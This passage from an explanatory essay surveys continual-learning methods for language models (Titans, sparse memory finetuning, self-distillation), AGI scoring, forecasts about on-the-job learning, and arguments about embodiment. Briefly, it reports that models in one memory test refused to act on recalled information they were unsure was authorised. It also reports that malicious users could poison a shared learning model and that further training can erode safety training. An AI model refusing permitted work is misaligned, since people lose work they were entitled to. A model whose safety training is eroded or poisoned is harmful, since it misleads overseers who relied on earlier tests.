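Another approach gives the model a separate component whose weights change during use, while the rest stay fixed. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a small neural network that serves as a memory. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, much as in ordinary attention. The memory takes the key as its input and tries to produce the value. The squared difference between its output and the value is its error, *ℓ*, and the memory's weights, *M*, change to reduce that error:

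$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t, \qquad M_t = S_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}$$

Here *g_t* is the gradient of *ℓ*, which shows how the memory would have to change to fit the current token. Behrouz and colleagues call this "surprise", because it is large when the token differs from what the memory would have produced. The factor *θ_t* sets how strongly this surprise affects the memory. *S_t* also includes some of the surprise from the preceding tokens, in a proportion set by *η_t*. For instance, the explanation that follows the sentence banning `eval()` can affect the memory even if none of its words is unexpected. The factor *α_t* controls forgetting, with 0 keeping everything and 1 clearing the memory. The model calculates all three factors from the text.

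Suppose, for simplicity, that the memory is one number, currently 0, and should return 3 for the key 1. The squared error is 9 and its gradient is −6. If *θ* is 0.25 and nothing carries over or fades, the memory rises to 1.5. When the same fact appears again, the gradient is only −3 and the memory rises by 0.75. Each repetition therefore changes the memory less, which leaves room for new information.

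Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 170 million to 760 million weights. In one test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. On the hardest version, the best Titans model scored 95%, while three other designs that compress what they read into a fixed amount of memory scored zero. Removing the *α* term, which lets the model forget, lowered accuracy on long inputs from 93% to 86%, presumably because old material filled the limited space. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original results difficult to reproduce.

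These tests measure memory within one long input, not learning that lasts. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a similar memory, uses the term "test time memorization" because typically no skill carries over to a new context once the system clears the memory. A developer could save the memory between sessions, but Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, object that a constantly updated memory network only moves catastrophic forgetting to a different part of the system.

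*Nested Learning* (2025) tries to make memories last longer by updating different parts of a model at different rates. Fast parts respond to recent text, while slow parts rarely change and so preserve older knowledge. Its test model, Hope, combines this with a version of Titans that can modify itself. The paper reports better continual learning than earlier designs, but treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity must discard something to make room. This seems to conflict with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' view that a large network usually has a solution that works for both an old task and a new one. Both could be right if a network has enough spare weights for ten video games but runs out over years of varied work.

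Hope has only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Hope's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough to solve the problem.

Test-time training is simpler in principle. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) has the model keep training on whatever it is reading, by predicting each next token just as it did before release. This compresses the text into the weights, whereas a KV cache stores every token separately. But an ordinary model is a poor starting point, because its developers optimised it to predict well without further training. The researchers therefore use two loops during the original training. The inner loop trains the model briefly on a sequence as if it were new text,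 and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this brief training works better.

### Updating only a small part of the weights

If forgetting happens because tasks share weights, one remedy is to store each new fact in weights that little else uses. Lin and colleagues' sparse memory finetuning uses a model in which one layer is a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value learned in training, and each token uses only 32 slots per head.

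Even these slots are not all safe to change, since some help with grammar or other general purposes. The method therefore borrows a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. It gives each slot *i* this score:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

The first factor is the slot's share of all slot uses in the new material. In the second, *|B|* is the number of background batches of ordinary training text (1,000 in the main experiments), and *n(i)* is how many of them use the slot. For a slot used in all 1,000 batches, the second factor is log(1001/1001), which is zero, so the method does not update it. For a slot used in only ten, it is about 4.5. The method updates only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

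Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, updating 500 slots at a time. They also tried full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and freezes the original ones. Then they tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the new facts:

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
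|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. Some facts needed very few slots. For example, the model needed to update only 25 slots to learn how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned for tampering with a drugs test.

These percentages are falls from a low starting score, apparently about 0.14 out of 1 for the models without memory slots. In the table, each method used the optimiser (the rule for turning errors into weight changes) that suited it best. With the simpler optimiser that the sparse method used, full finetuning and LoRA forgot less but also learned less. Lin and colleagues say the sparse method still forgot less when every method used the same, more complex optimiser. The experiment stopped at 1,000 facts, and a working assistant would have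 to learn far more. If every further 1,000 facts lowered the score by another 11% of its remaining value, it would fall by about two-thirds after 10,000.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots to models that have already finished pretraining, so developers might not have to start from scratch. In tests on trivia questions, models finetuned with the sparse method adapted quickly with minimal forgetting. Fully finetuned models learned little, and their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell sharply.

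Lin and colleagues acknowledge that facts are also the easiest case for ordinary search. They want coding agents to improve with experience, which is difficult to achieve by looking things up, and they name harder tasks and larger models as the next step. A skill such as debugging may not fit into a few hundred slots as easily as a fact such as a swimmer's ban.

### Training a model on its own experience

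How much a model forgets also depends on whose answers it trains on. Supervised finetuning trains it to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in language and robot models. Both reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better.

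They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour moves from where it started. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If a model used `eval()` in 90% of the calculators it wrote and now uses it in half, the KL divergence between its new and old choices is about 0.51 nats. Many changes in behaviour would solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a small one because it starts from answers the model already gives, while supervised finetuning can pull the model towards a very different way of writing.

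However, reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and much ordinary work has none. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the score with examples of good work. The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it has an example in its prompt; as the student, it has only the request. Training brings the student closer to the teacher by reducing this loss:

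$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi(y|x,c)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *c* is the example, and *y* is an answer the student wrote. The fraction divides the student's probability of writing that answer by the teacher's, so the loss is high when the student writes answers the teacher would be unlikely to write. This loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the divergence calculated in the opposite direction.

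Suppose the model is asked for a calculator, and the example is a colleague's version that uses a parser to read the sum without running it as code. The student starts writing a version with `eval()`. The teacher, which has the colleague's code in its prompt, gives `eval()` a low probability at that point and the parser a high one. Training shifts the student's probabilities in the same direction, and after enough such examples the model should choose the parser even without an example in its prompt.

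Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the teacher was good enough to learn from, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. On its own, the model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests. The teacher, which is the same model with a suitable example in its prompt, chose correctly for 100%, though the student doesn't automatically reach that score. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, at a distance of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by supervised finetuning.

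They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each task while keeping its performance on the others. With supervised finetuning, its score on each task dropped once training on the next began. An employee learns far more than three tasks in a year, but this test is closer to learning on the job than memorising trivia is.

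Self-distillation can teach a model only what it can already do when given an example, so it may help less with skills completely new to the model. Someone must also supply the examples. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher feedback, such as error messages, instead of examples. That would suit programming, where failed tests are plentiful.

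### Frontier models and small ones

The language models whose sizes are given above have between 170 million and 10 billion weights. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion, about 100 times as many as the largest of them. EWC's original results come from much smaller networks that played video games and recognized digits.

Some forms of these methods run on frontier models. Developers train large models with reinforcement learning, but only before release and in big batches. Google also lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. Transformer reports that this works for small adjustments but not for larger changes in skill.

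Frontier models also use a basic memory that updates as they read. Most of Kimi K3's layers, for example, use linear attention, which Behrouz and colleagues describe as a memory that adds each new key and value to a fixed-size table. Titans replaces the table with a small network and adds the rules for surprise and forgetting. The table's contents last for only one context, however, so the model learns nothing permanent from them.

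It is unclear whether the more ambitious results would hold at larger scale. Larger models have more spare weights and are usually better at learning from an example in the prompt, which should make them better teachers in self-distillation. But in the experiments on models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Those experiments used a series of instruction datasets, and part of the loss may have been recoverable, so they don't establish that a trillion-weight model would do even worse.

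### Combining a stable model with separate memories

A system can both change its weights and keep notes. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a design with three parts. The core model has general knowledge and skills and rarely changes. A working memory holds what is relevant to the current task, and a long-term memory stores facts and experiences across sessions.

While working, the system retrieves useful experiences from long-term memory and stores new ones without changing the core model. During quiet periods, it replays what it has stored and trains the core model on the most useful parts. It can then compress or delete some old records. The design resembles a common account of the human brain, in which the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly, partly during sleep.

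The assistant would store a new ban on `eval()` in long-term memory and could apply it at once. If it reviewed hundreds of programs over the following months, occasional training could teach the core model to recognise unsafe code in general. The assistant would then need to retrieve fewer notes and might spot dangers that its notes don't cover.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that neither method is enough alone. Notes and long contexts keep growing, and a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. Frequent training is expensive and unstable. Their comparison of ways to store a memory also shows why a single store is unlikely to do everything well:

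| Form of memory | Capacity | Risk of overwriting | Deleting one item | Use on related problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, images or logs | Grows with use | Low | Easy | Limited |
| A separate list of numbers for each item | Grows with use | Low | Easy | Partial |
| The weights of a neural network | Fixed by its size | High | Difficult | Strong |

The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, and its training step could cause forgetting, like any other change to the weights. Training infrequently reduces this risk, and the researchers also suggest confining each update to the relevant part of the network and training on the model's own outputs. Sparse memory finetuning and self-distillation are early versions of these two safeguards, but small-scale success with each is only modest evidence that they would work together.

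*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that the core model may not need to change. An agent could instead keep improving its notes, and its rules for writing and retrieving them, based on how well its tasks turn out. This avoids damage to the weights, though an old note can still become unreachable if newer ones always rank above it in searches. The disagreement is over whether written notes are enough to give an agent a skill. A note can list the steps for tracking down a bug, but people who know the steps still get faster with practice, and tests of memory so far don't show whether agents can improve in the same way from notes alone.

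### Obstacles to deployment

A method that works in the laboratory must also work for millions of users. If they all shared one set of changing weights, one team's ban on `eval()` could affect the code the model writes for everyone else, and one user's private information could reach others. Transformer notes that malicious users could also teach such a model to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users could make it forget its original training.

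Giving each user separate weights would prevent this, but full copies are far too large. A rack of 72 GB300 chips could store only about 41 copies of Kimi K2.6, with no room left for context. The chips would also have to read a different set of weights for each user, instead of reading one shared set for many users at once.

LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for separate weights, since each user's additional weights (an adapter) take up about as much memory as a short phone video. But an adapter's small size limits how much it can learn. Combining what several adapters have learned is still difficult, according to Dorovatas and colleagues, and a system with many of them may choose the wrong one for a request. An adapter also works only with the model it was made for, so when the developer releases a new model, each user's adapter has to be converted or retrained, whereas written notes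 can be reused unchanged.

Learning from long projects raises the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions led to a result. An agent might choose a data format in January that delays a product launch in April. At 500 requests a day, it would have made about 45,000 requests in between. Learning only that the launch was late would give it almost no information about which of them to change. Titans' measure of surprise wouldn't solve this, because an unexpected event may have had no effect on the outcome, and a bad decision may have looked routine at the time.

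Most research avoids this difficulty by dividing experience into separate tasks, announcing when each begins, or resetting the environment after a failure. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties an agent should have in order to learn throughout one continuous life, including memory and credit assignment over long delays. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten. The list is their own selection, and an agent could probably be useful without every item on it. But demonstrating the abilities separately doesn't show that they work together, and a long project would need several at once.

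The third obstacle is safety testing. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that its users will get the same model. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reports. The TRACE results support her warning, since ordinary training on new tasks was enough to weaken safety training. Meinert and colleagues also describe cases in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and recovers later, so a test before the drop or after the recovery could miss the problem.

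Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A developer can delete a false note, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated training can turn temporary feedback, or the agent's own errors, into lasting behaviour. Infrequent training would make checking easier, because the developer could save each version, test it before anyone used it and return to the previous one if it failed. But if each user had a separate adapter, there would be millions of versions to test.

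## Whether missing long-term memory would delay general AI

An assistant that learns nothing lasting from its work can still be very useful. How much the lack of long-term memory would delay general AI depends partly on the role of memory in the definition used, and partly on how well notes and long contexts can replace learning.

### A score built from ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define general AI in *A Definition of AGI* as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over about a century of analysing intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means general AI. The list deliberately leaves out physical skills.

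| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Retrieval covers how fluently and accurately a model uses what it already knows. To test storage of new information, a tester tells the model something, then asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. The model might have to repeat a phone number, explain the plot of a 3,000-word story, use a cipher it has learned by name, or keep using Oxford commas without a reminder.

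The tester must switch off external tools during the storage tests, which probably explains part of the zero score. An assistant with a notes file could repeat a phone number two days later. The rule's only example of a tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether a product's own memory feature counts. But Hendrycks and colleagues call both searching stored documents and relying on huge contexts "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. People also use notebooks, and a reader commenting on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* objects that human ability varies by orders of magnitude depending on the tools and time allowed, so any human standard is somewhat arbitrary.

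In another respect, the storage tests may be too easy, because most of them check only whether a system retains information after a delay. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it, which means generalising from it and adapting to change. It also notes that there is little detail on how the abilities were scored, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could score them differently.

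In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better when it runs inside agent software, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. The result would also depend on whether the agent's notes are allowed.

### What a zero does to the total

Because the overall score is a plain average, a system that scored zero on storage but was perfect at everything else would score 90%. GPT-5 with perfect storage and no other improvement would score 67%. Storage is the largest single gap in GPT-5's profile, but it accounts for only 10 of the 43 missing points.

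Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and nothing on storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average with a family of means:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *sᵢ* is the score on ability *i*, from 0 to 100, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together), so a single zero reduces the total to zero. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest ability counts. Applied to GPT-5's published scores, the formula gives:

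| How the scores are combined | GPT-5 | With storage at 30% | With storage at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% | 67% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 61% |
| Weakest ability only | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Increasing storage from nothing to 30% barely changes the average score but greatly raises the geometric mean. Going from 30% to 100% helps much less, because other weak abilities then hold the score down. If only the weakest ability counts, GPT-5 with a perfect memory would still score 30%, because of its speed.

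Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5, based on an earlier version of its scores that totalled 58%. The exact figure means little because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for each zero score, which keeps the formula from breaking down when *p* is negative. This substitution makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% instead of zero. A number a thousand times smaller would halve it to about 8%.

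The best way to combine the scores depends on the work. Someone who asks a chatbot unrelated questions loses little if it forgets them afterwards, so an average is reasonable. An average is less suitable for work like an employee's, because someone who forgot each day's work by the next morning would be hard to keep on, even if they were very good at mathematics.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that general AI will be delayed because language models lack the ability to learn on the job, which makes employees valuable. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, self-contained tasks that take in and produce text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became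 extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, while the models did not improve from one job to the next.

Patel compares writing prompts to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. However good the instructions get, nobody learns to play from them. Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation when the summary had left out the reason for it.

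In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. The four-year gap only roughly indicates how much delay he expected from poor on-the-job learning, because the later forecast also covers many more kinds of work. He expected AI's usefulness to jump once this problem was solved, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

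Patel had not changed his mind by the end of the year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if the companies were close to a system that learned like a person. But a company might pay for such training to sell better products now even if it expected a better learner in two years, which weakens his argument.

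Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). One of his complaints, quoted by Willison (2025), was almost the opposite of forgetting: models kept misunderstanding his unusual code because they remembered too well how people normally write such programs.

Karpathy has since changed his view of coding agents. In October he predicted a "decade of agents", but The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he thinks they crossed a threshold of coherence in December. Neither article mentions a new estimate for general AI, so he has apparently kept his old one. He still finds faults in the agents, such as building on wrong assumptions without checking them and writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do. These complaints are mostly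 about judgement, so better memory alone would not satisfy him.

### Long contexts and nearby ideas

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an August 2025 interview quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he said that models already learn within their context, that developers could train them to do this better, and that a model could update its weights as it reads. He thought "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now" might work. Researchers have since tested several such methods, mostly on small models.

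A long enough context would make the end of a session less important. Todd estimates that a current model's context holds about a week of experience, far less than the six months Patel would give a new video editor. Anything older has to be kept as notes or summaries.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott expect routine engineering to close every gap in GPT-5's profile except memory storage, which they think probably needs one "standard breakthrough". They use that term for advances such as the first reasoning models in 2024, which they place between routine engineering and paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

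No model can reach 95% without functioning long-term memory, because even with perfect scores on the other nine abilities, it would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that someone makes the breakthrough by the end of 2028. It doesn't imply that AI will learn a job as well as a person does, because a system could get those points by remembering stories and phone numbers.

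Reasoning models are only a partly reassuring precedent. Patel uses them to argue that simple ideas can take a long time to work. Training a model to solve problems with checkable answers sounds easy, but by his count the first reasoning model came two years after GPT-4.

Two replies under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay explain how the delay could be shorter. One, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. It argues that once AI can do the coding for AI research, research will speed up so much that an idea otherwise expected in 2032 could arrive in 2028. Before then, companies might make do with retraining their models every week, and later every day, on records of their work.

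In the other reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, treats learning on the job as a matter of degree. He suggests that people mostly learn by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning works similarly. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but they are improving in both respects. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3×10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of what the largest training runs use. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become vastly superhuman with existing hardware. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before that happens, which would make poor memory much less of an obstacle than Patel thinks.

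### What agents managed in 2026

Recent models reportedly finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. Notes and summaries do much to make this possible, but a poor memory matters unusually little in software work. An agent converting a large program to a new language can see from the converted files and failed tests what remains to be done. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that the length of a task, the length of a context and the persistence of memory can vary independently, since the software running a model can keep a long task going in a short context by repeatedly summarising the context. An agent could therefore finish a week-long conversion without getting any better at the next one.

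Agents do worse in messier settings. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real shop and a real café, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. Todd says the models of early 2026 were worse than almost anyone at managing things that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. But this doesn't show that memory was the problem, because Todd also lists poor visual navigation and trouble with scammers, either of which could ruin a long project.

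Even when a model fails to use remembered information, the cause may not be its memory. In one small test reported in *When Does Memory Help?*, models sometimes recalled the right value but refused to act on it because they couldn't tell whether anyone had authorised it.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, isolate learning more directly. They compare a system that keeps its experience of a series of related problems with the same system starting afresh on each one, and divide the difference by the room for improvement:

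$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. In one of the six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately confusing names, and earns more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

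The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and ACE, a dedicated memory system that cost more to run than any other, gained only 8.6%. These results support Amodei's claim that models learn in context, but the systems still missed most of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them.

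A larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments. An agent must pass each one to unlock the next, where it can use what it learned earlier. The weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These low scores don't by themselves show that agents fail to learn. An agent that learned nothing and had the same 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the assignments, close to Opus 5's results. So the totals give little sign of improvement within a task. But later assignments may be harder, so an agent could be learning even if its pass rate stays steady. The exam would be more informative with a fresh copy of the agent attempting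 each assignment, as in the tests by Asawa and colleagues.

### Telling learning from good notes

*Continual Learning Exam* describes learning as an update to two things, the model's weights *θ* and the notes and skills *s* stored outside it. When the weights are frozen, an experience *e* can change only the second:

$$U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

Everything such an agent has learned is therefore in its notes. A fresh copy with the same notes would perform just as well, whereas a new saxophone student who has read the teacher's instructions is still a beginner. The important question for general AI is whether note-taking produces the same results as a person's practice. Whether it counts as real learning is partly a question of definition.

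The clearest evidence would come from giving people and agents the same long series of unfamiliar problems. If the agents improved as much as the people over several months, notes would be a good enough substitute for long-term memory. Patel would be right that something is missing if the agents stopped improving once their history no longer fit in the context window. An agent that is learning should also handle new variations of the problems and need fewer steps over time.

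*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares people with fixed-weight models on new text-based games whose hidden rules players have to discover. The best human players reached higher peak scores than any of the models, and people tried more varied strategies. More elaborate self-improvement methods did not always help the models. The models may therefore lack good exploration as much as memory, since they can't remember the results of a strategy they have never tried. The games are much shorter than jobs, so the gap could be larger or smaller over six months of work.

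An agent's improvement after feedback is weaker evidence. In *Continual Learning Exam*, telling agents what was wrong and letting them resubmit raised the share of assignments they passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from correcting the same piece of work, which an agent can do without remembering anything for the next assignment.

### Why a discovery is hard to date

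Forecasters can extrapolate supply trends. Across Epoch AI's range of growth rates, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes 3.9 to 5.0 years. The trend might break, but there would usually be some warning, such as cancelled chip orders or delays in building power stations.

The range of likely dates is much wider if progress depends on a discovery. If on-the-job learning has the same chance of being solved each year, and a 50% chance of being solved within seven years, roughly as in Patel's forecast, the annual chance is about 9%. There is then a one-in-ten chance that it is solved within about a year, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 23 years. After five years of failure, the expected remaining wait would be as long as it was at the start.

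The yearly chance probably won't stay the same, and forecasters disagree about whether it will rise or fall. Khoja's forecast implies about a 20% chance each year through 2028 of reaching a 95% score, then about 37% a year for the next two years if nobody has succeeded by then. Patel expects the yearly chance of general AI to fall sharply after 2030, when he thinks training compute can no longer grow at its present rate. If he is right, a shortage of chips or electricity could also delay the discovery of a working long-term memory.

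*Continual Learning* concludes that any confident date for general AI is an illusion, because there is no measured progress on continual learning to extrapolate. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models have made no progress on it. GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores of zero seem to support this claim, but they come from tests that forbid outside tools. Asawa and colleagues measured a 25% gain, which gives forecasters a starting point above zero. If later models reached 40% and then 55% on the same tasks, forecasters could extrapolate the trend, though it might still level off before agents learned as well as people do.

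## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Language models have no bodies, and some researchers think this will stop them from becoming general AI even with a working long-term memory. Some argue that words mean nothing to a system that has never sensed or handled the things they refer to. Others argue that physical experience is the only practical way to learn how the world works, so a system without it will keep making mistakes about objects, space and movement. Some definitions of general AI also include physical work, which requires a robot even if thinking doesn't require a body.

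### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown symbol with others, and looking those up leads only to more unknown symbols. Harnad thinks codebreakers can decipher lost languages only because they already know another language and the world it describes.

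His target is symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols. The argument runs:

1. A symbolic program handles its symbols purely by their shape.
2. Defining symbols with other symbols never gives any of them a meaning.
3. So the basic symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

Harnad proposes that words ultimately get their meaning through the senses. A learner sees many horses, picks out the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. Words learned this way can then define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a sentence describing it as a striped horse, without ever seeing a zebra.

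The argument is weakest when applied to today's models. Harnad doesn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and even suggests using them as the part that learns what horses look like. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also notes that the problem he described concerns only symbolic AI. But a network trained purely on text has only words to learn from, so the dictionary remains a fair comparison.

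A larger difficulty is that the argument concerns what symbols mean to a system, which may not affect what the system can do. Harnad borrows another illustration from the philosopher John Searle, who imagines answering questions in Chinese by following rules. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. If that is possible, a system could match people on every written test without understanding anything, and it would get full marks on those tests under a definition based on performance.

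Some critics predict that the lack of meaning will affect performance. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" of intelligence, because it can't connect what it says to the world. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a test of conversation alone from one that also covers a robot's abilities to sense and act. A system without a body would fail the robot test by definition.

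### Brooks's case for starting with action

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that researchers were building intelligence in the wrong order. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that could move around, find food and avoid danger, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act well, so AI research should begin with complete robots that cope with the real world.

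He built his robots in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. The robot didn't need a detailed central model of the room, because it could look again whenever it had to locate something.

The weak step in Brooks's argument is inferring how hard an ability is to build from how long it took to evolve. Evolution worked without written knowledge, whereas language models learn from text that people have already written. They can now program and do advanced mathematics without being able to move around a room, so reasoning doesn't have to come after movement. Brooks could reply that the models depend on the physical experience of the people who wrote the text. But if models can learn enough from the text, a developer of general AI doesn't need to reproduce that experience.

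### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the case against language models in its simplest form. Language models have no senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models have no genuine thought. He accepts that the first premise is open to dispute, since text is a kind of input and many models now process images and sound. His main target is the claim that thought requires senses, which he rejects as follows:

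1. We can imagine, without any apparent contradiction, a being that thinks about arithmetic but has never sensed anything.
2. What we can imagine in this way is possible, unless something shows otherwise.
3. Nothing we know about thought shows otherwise.
4. So thinking does not require senses.

Chalmers focuses mostly on the third step. He considers theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body and movement. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on these things, but much less plausible that all do. For example, fully understanding "red" may require sight, but it is hard to see why understanding "two" would.

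He accepts that a being without senses would have a limited mind. It could not fully grasp what "loud" or "painful" means, what it is to walk or ride a bicycle, or perhaps space as people experience it. If it could read and write, it could know far more. It could think about Barack Obama, for instance, because its use of the name would trace back through other people's words to the man, much as most people's does.

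The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from what we can imagine to what is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though water can't exist without it. Chalmers accepts that researchers might discover some hidden feature of thought that ties it to the senses, and he calls his own arguments far from conclusive.

Even if Chalmers is right that a mind without senses could exist, that doesn't show how to build one. He thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. His argument removes one reason for saying that language models can't understand anything, but it leaves open whether they can learn enough from text.

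### LeCun's world models and V-JEPA 2

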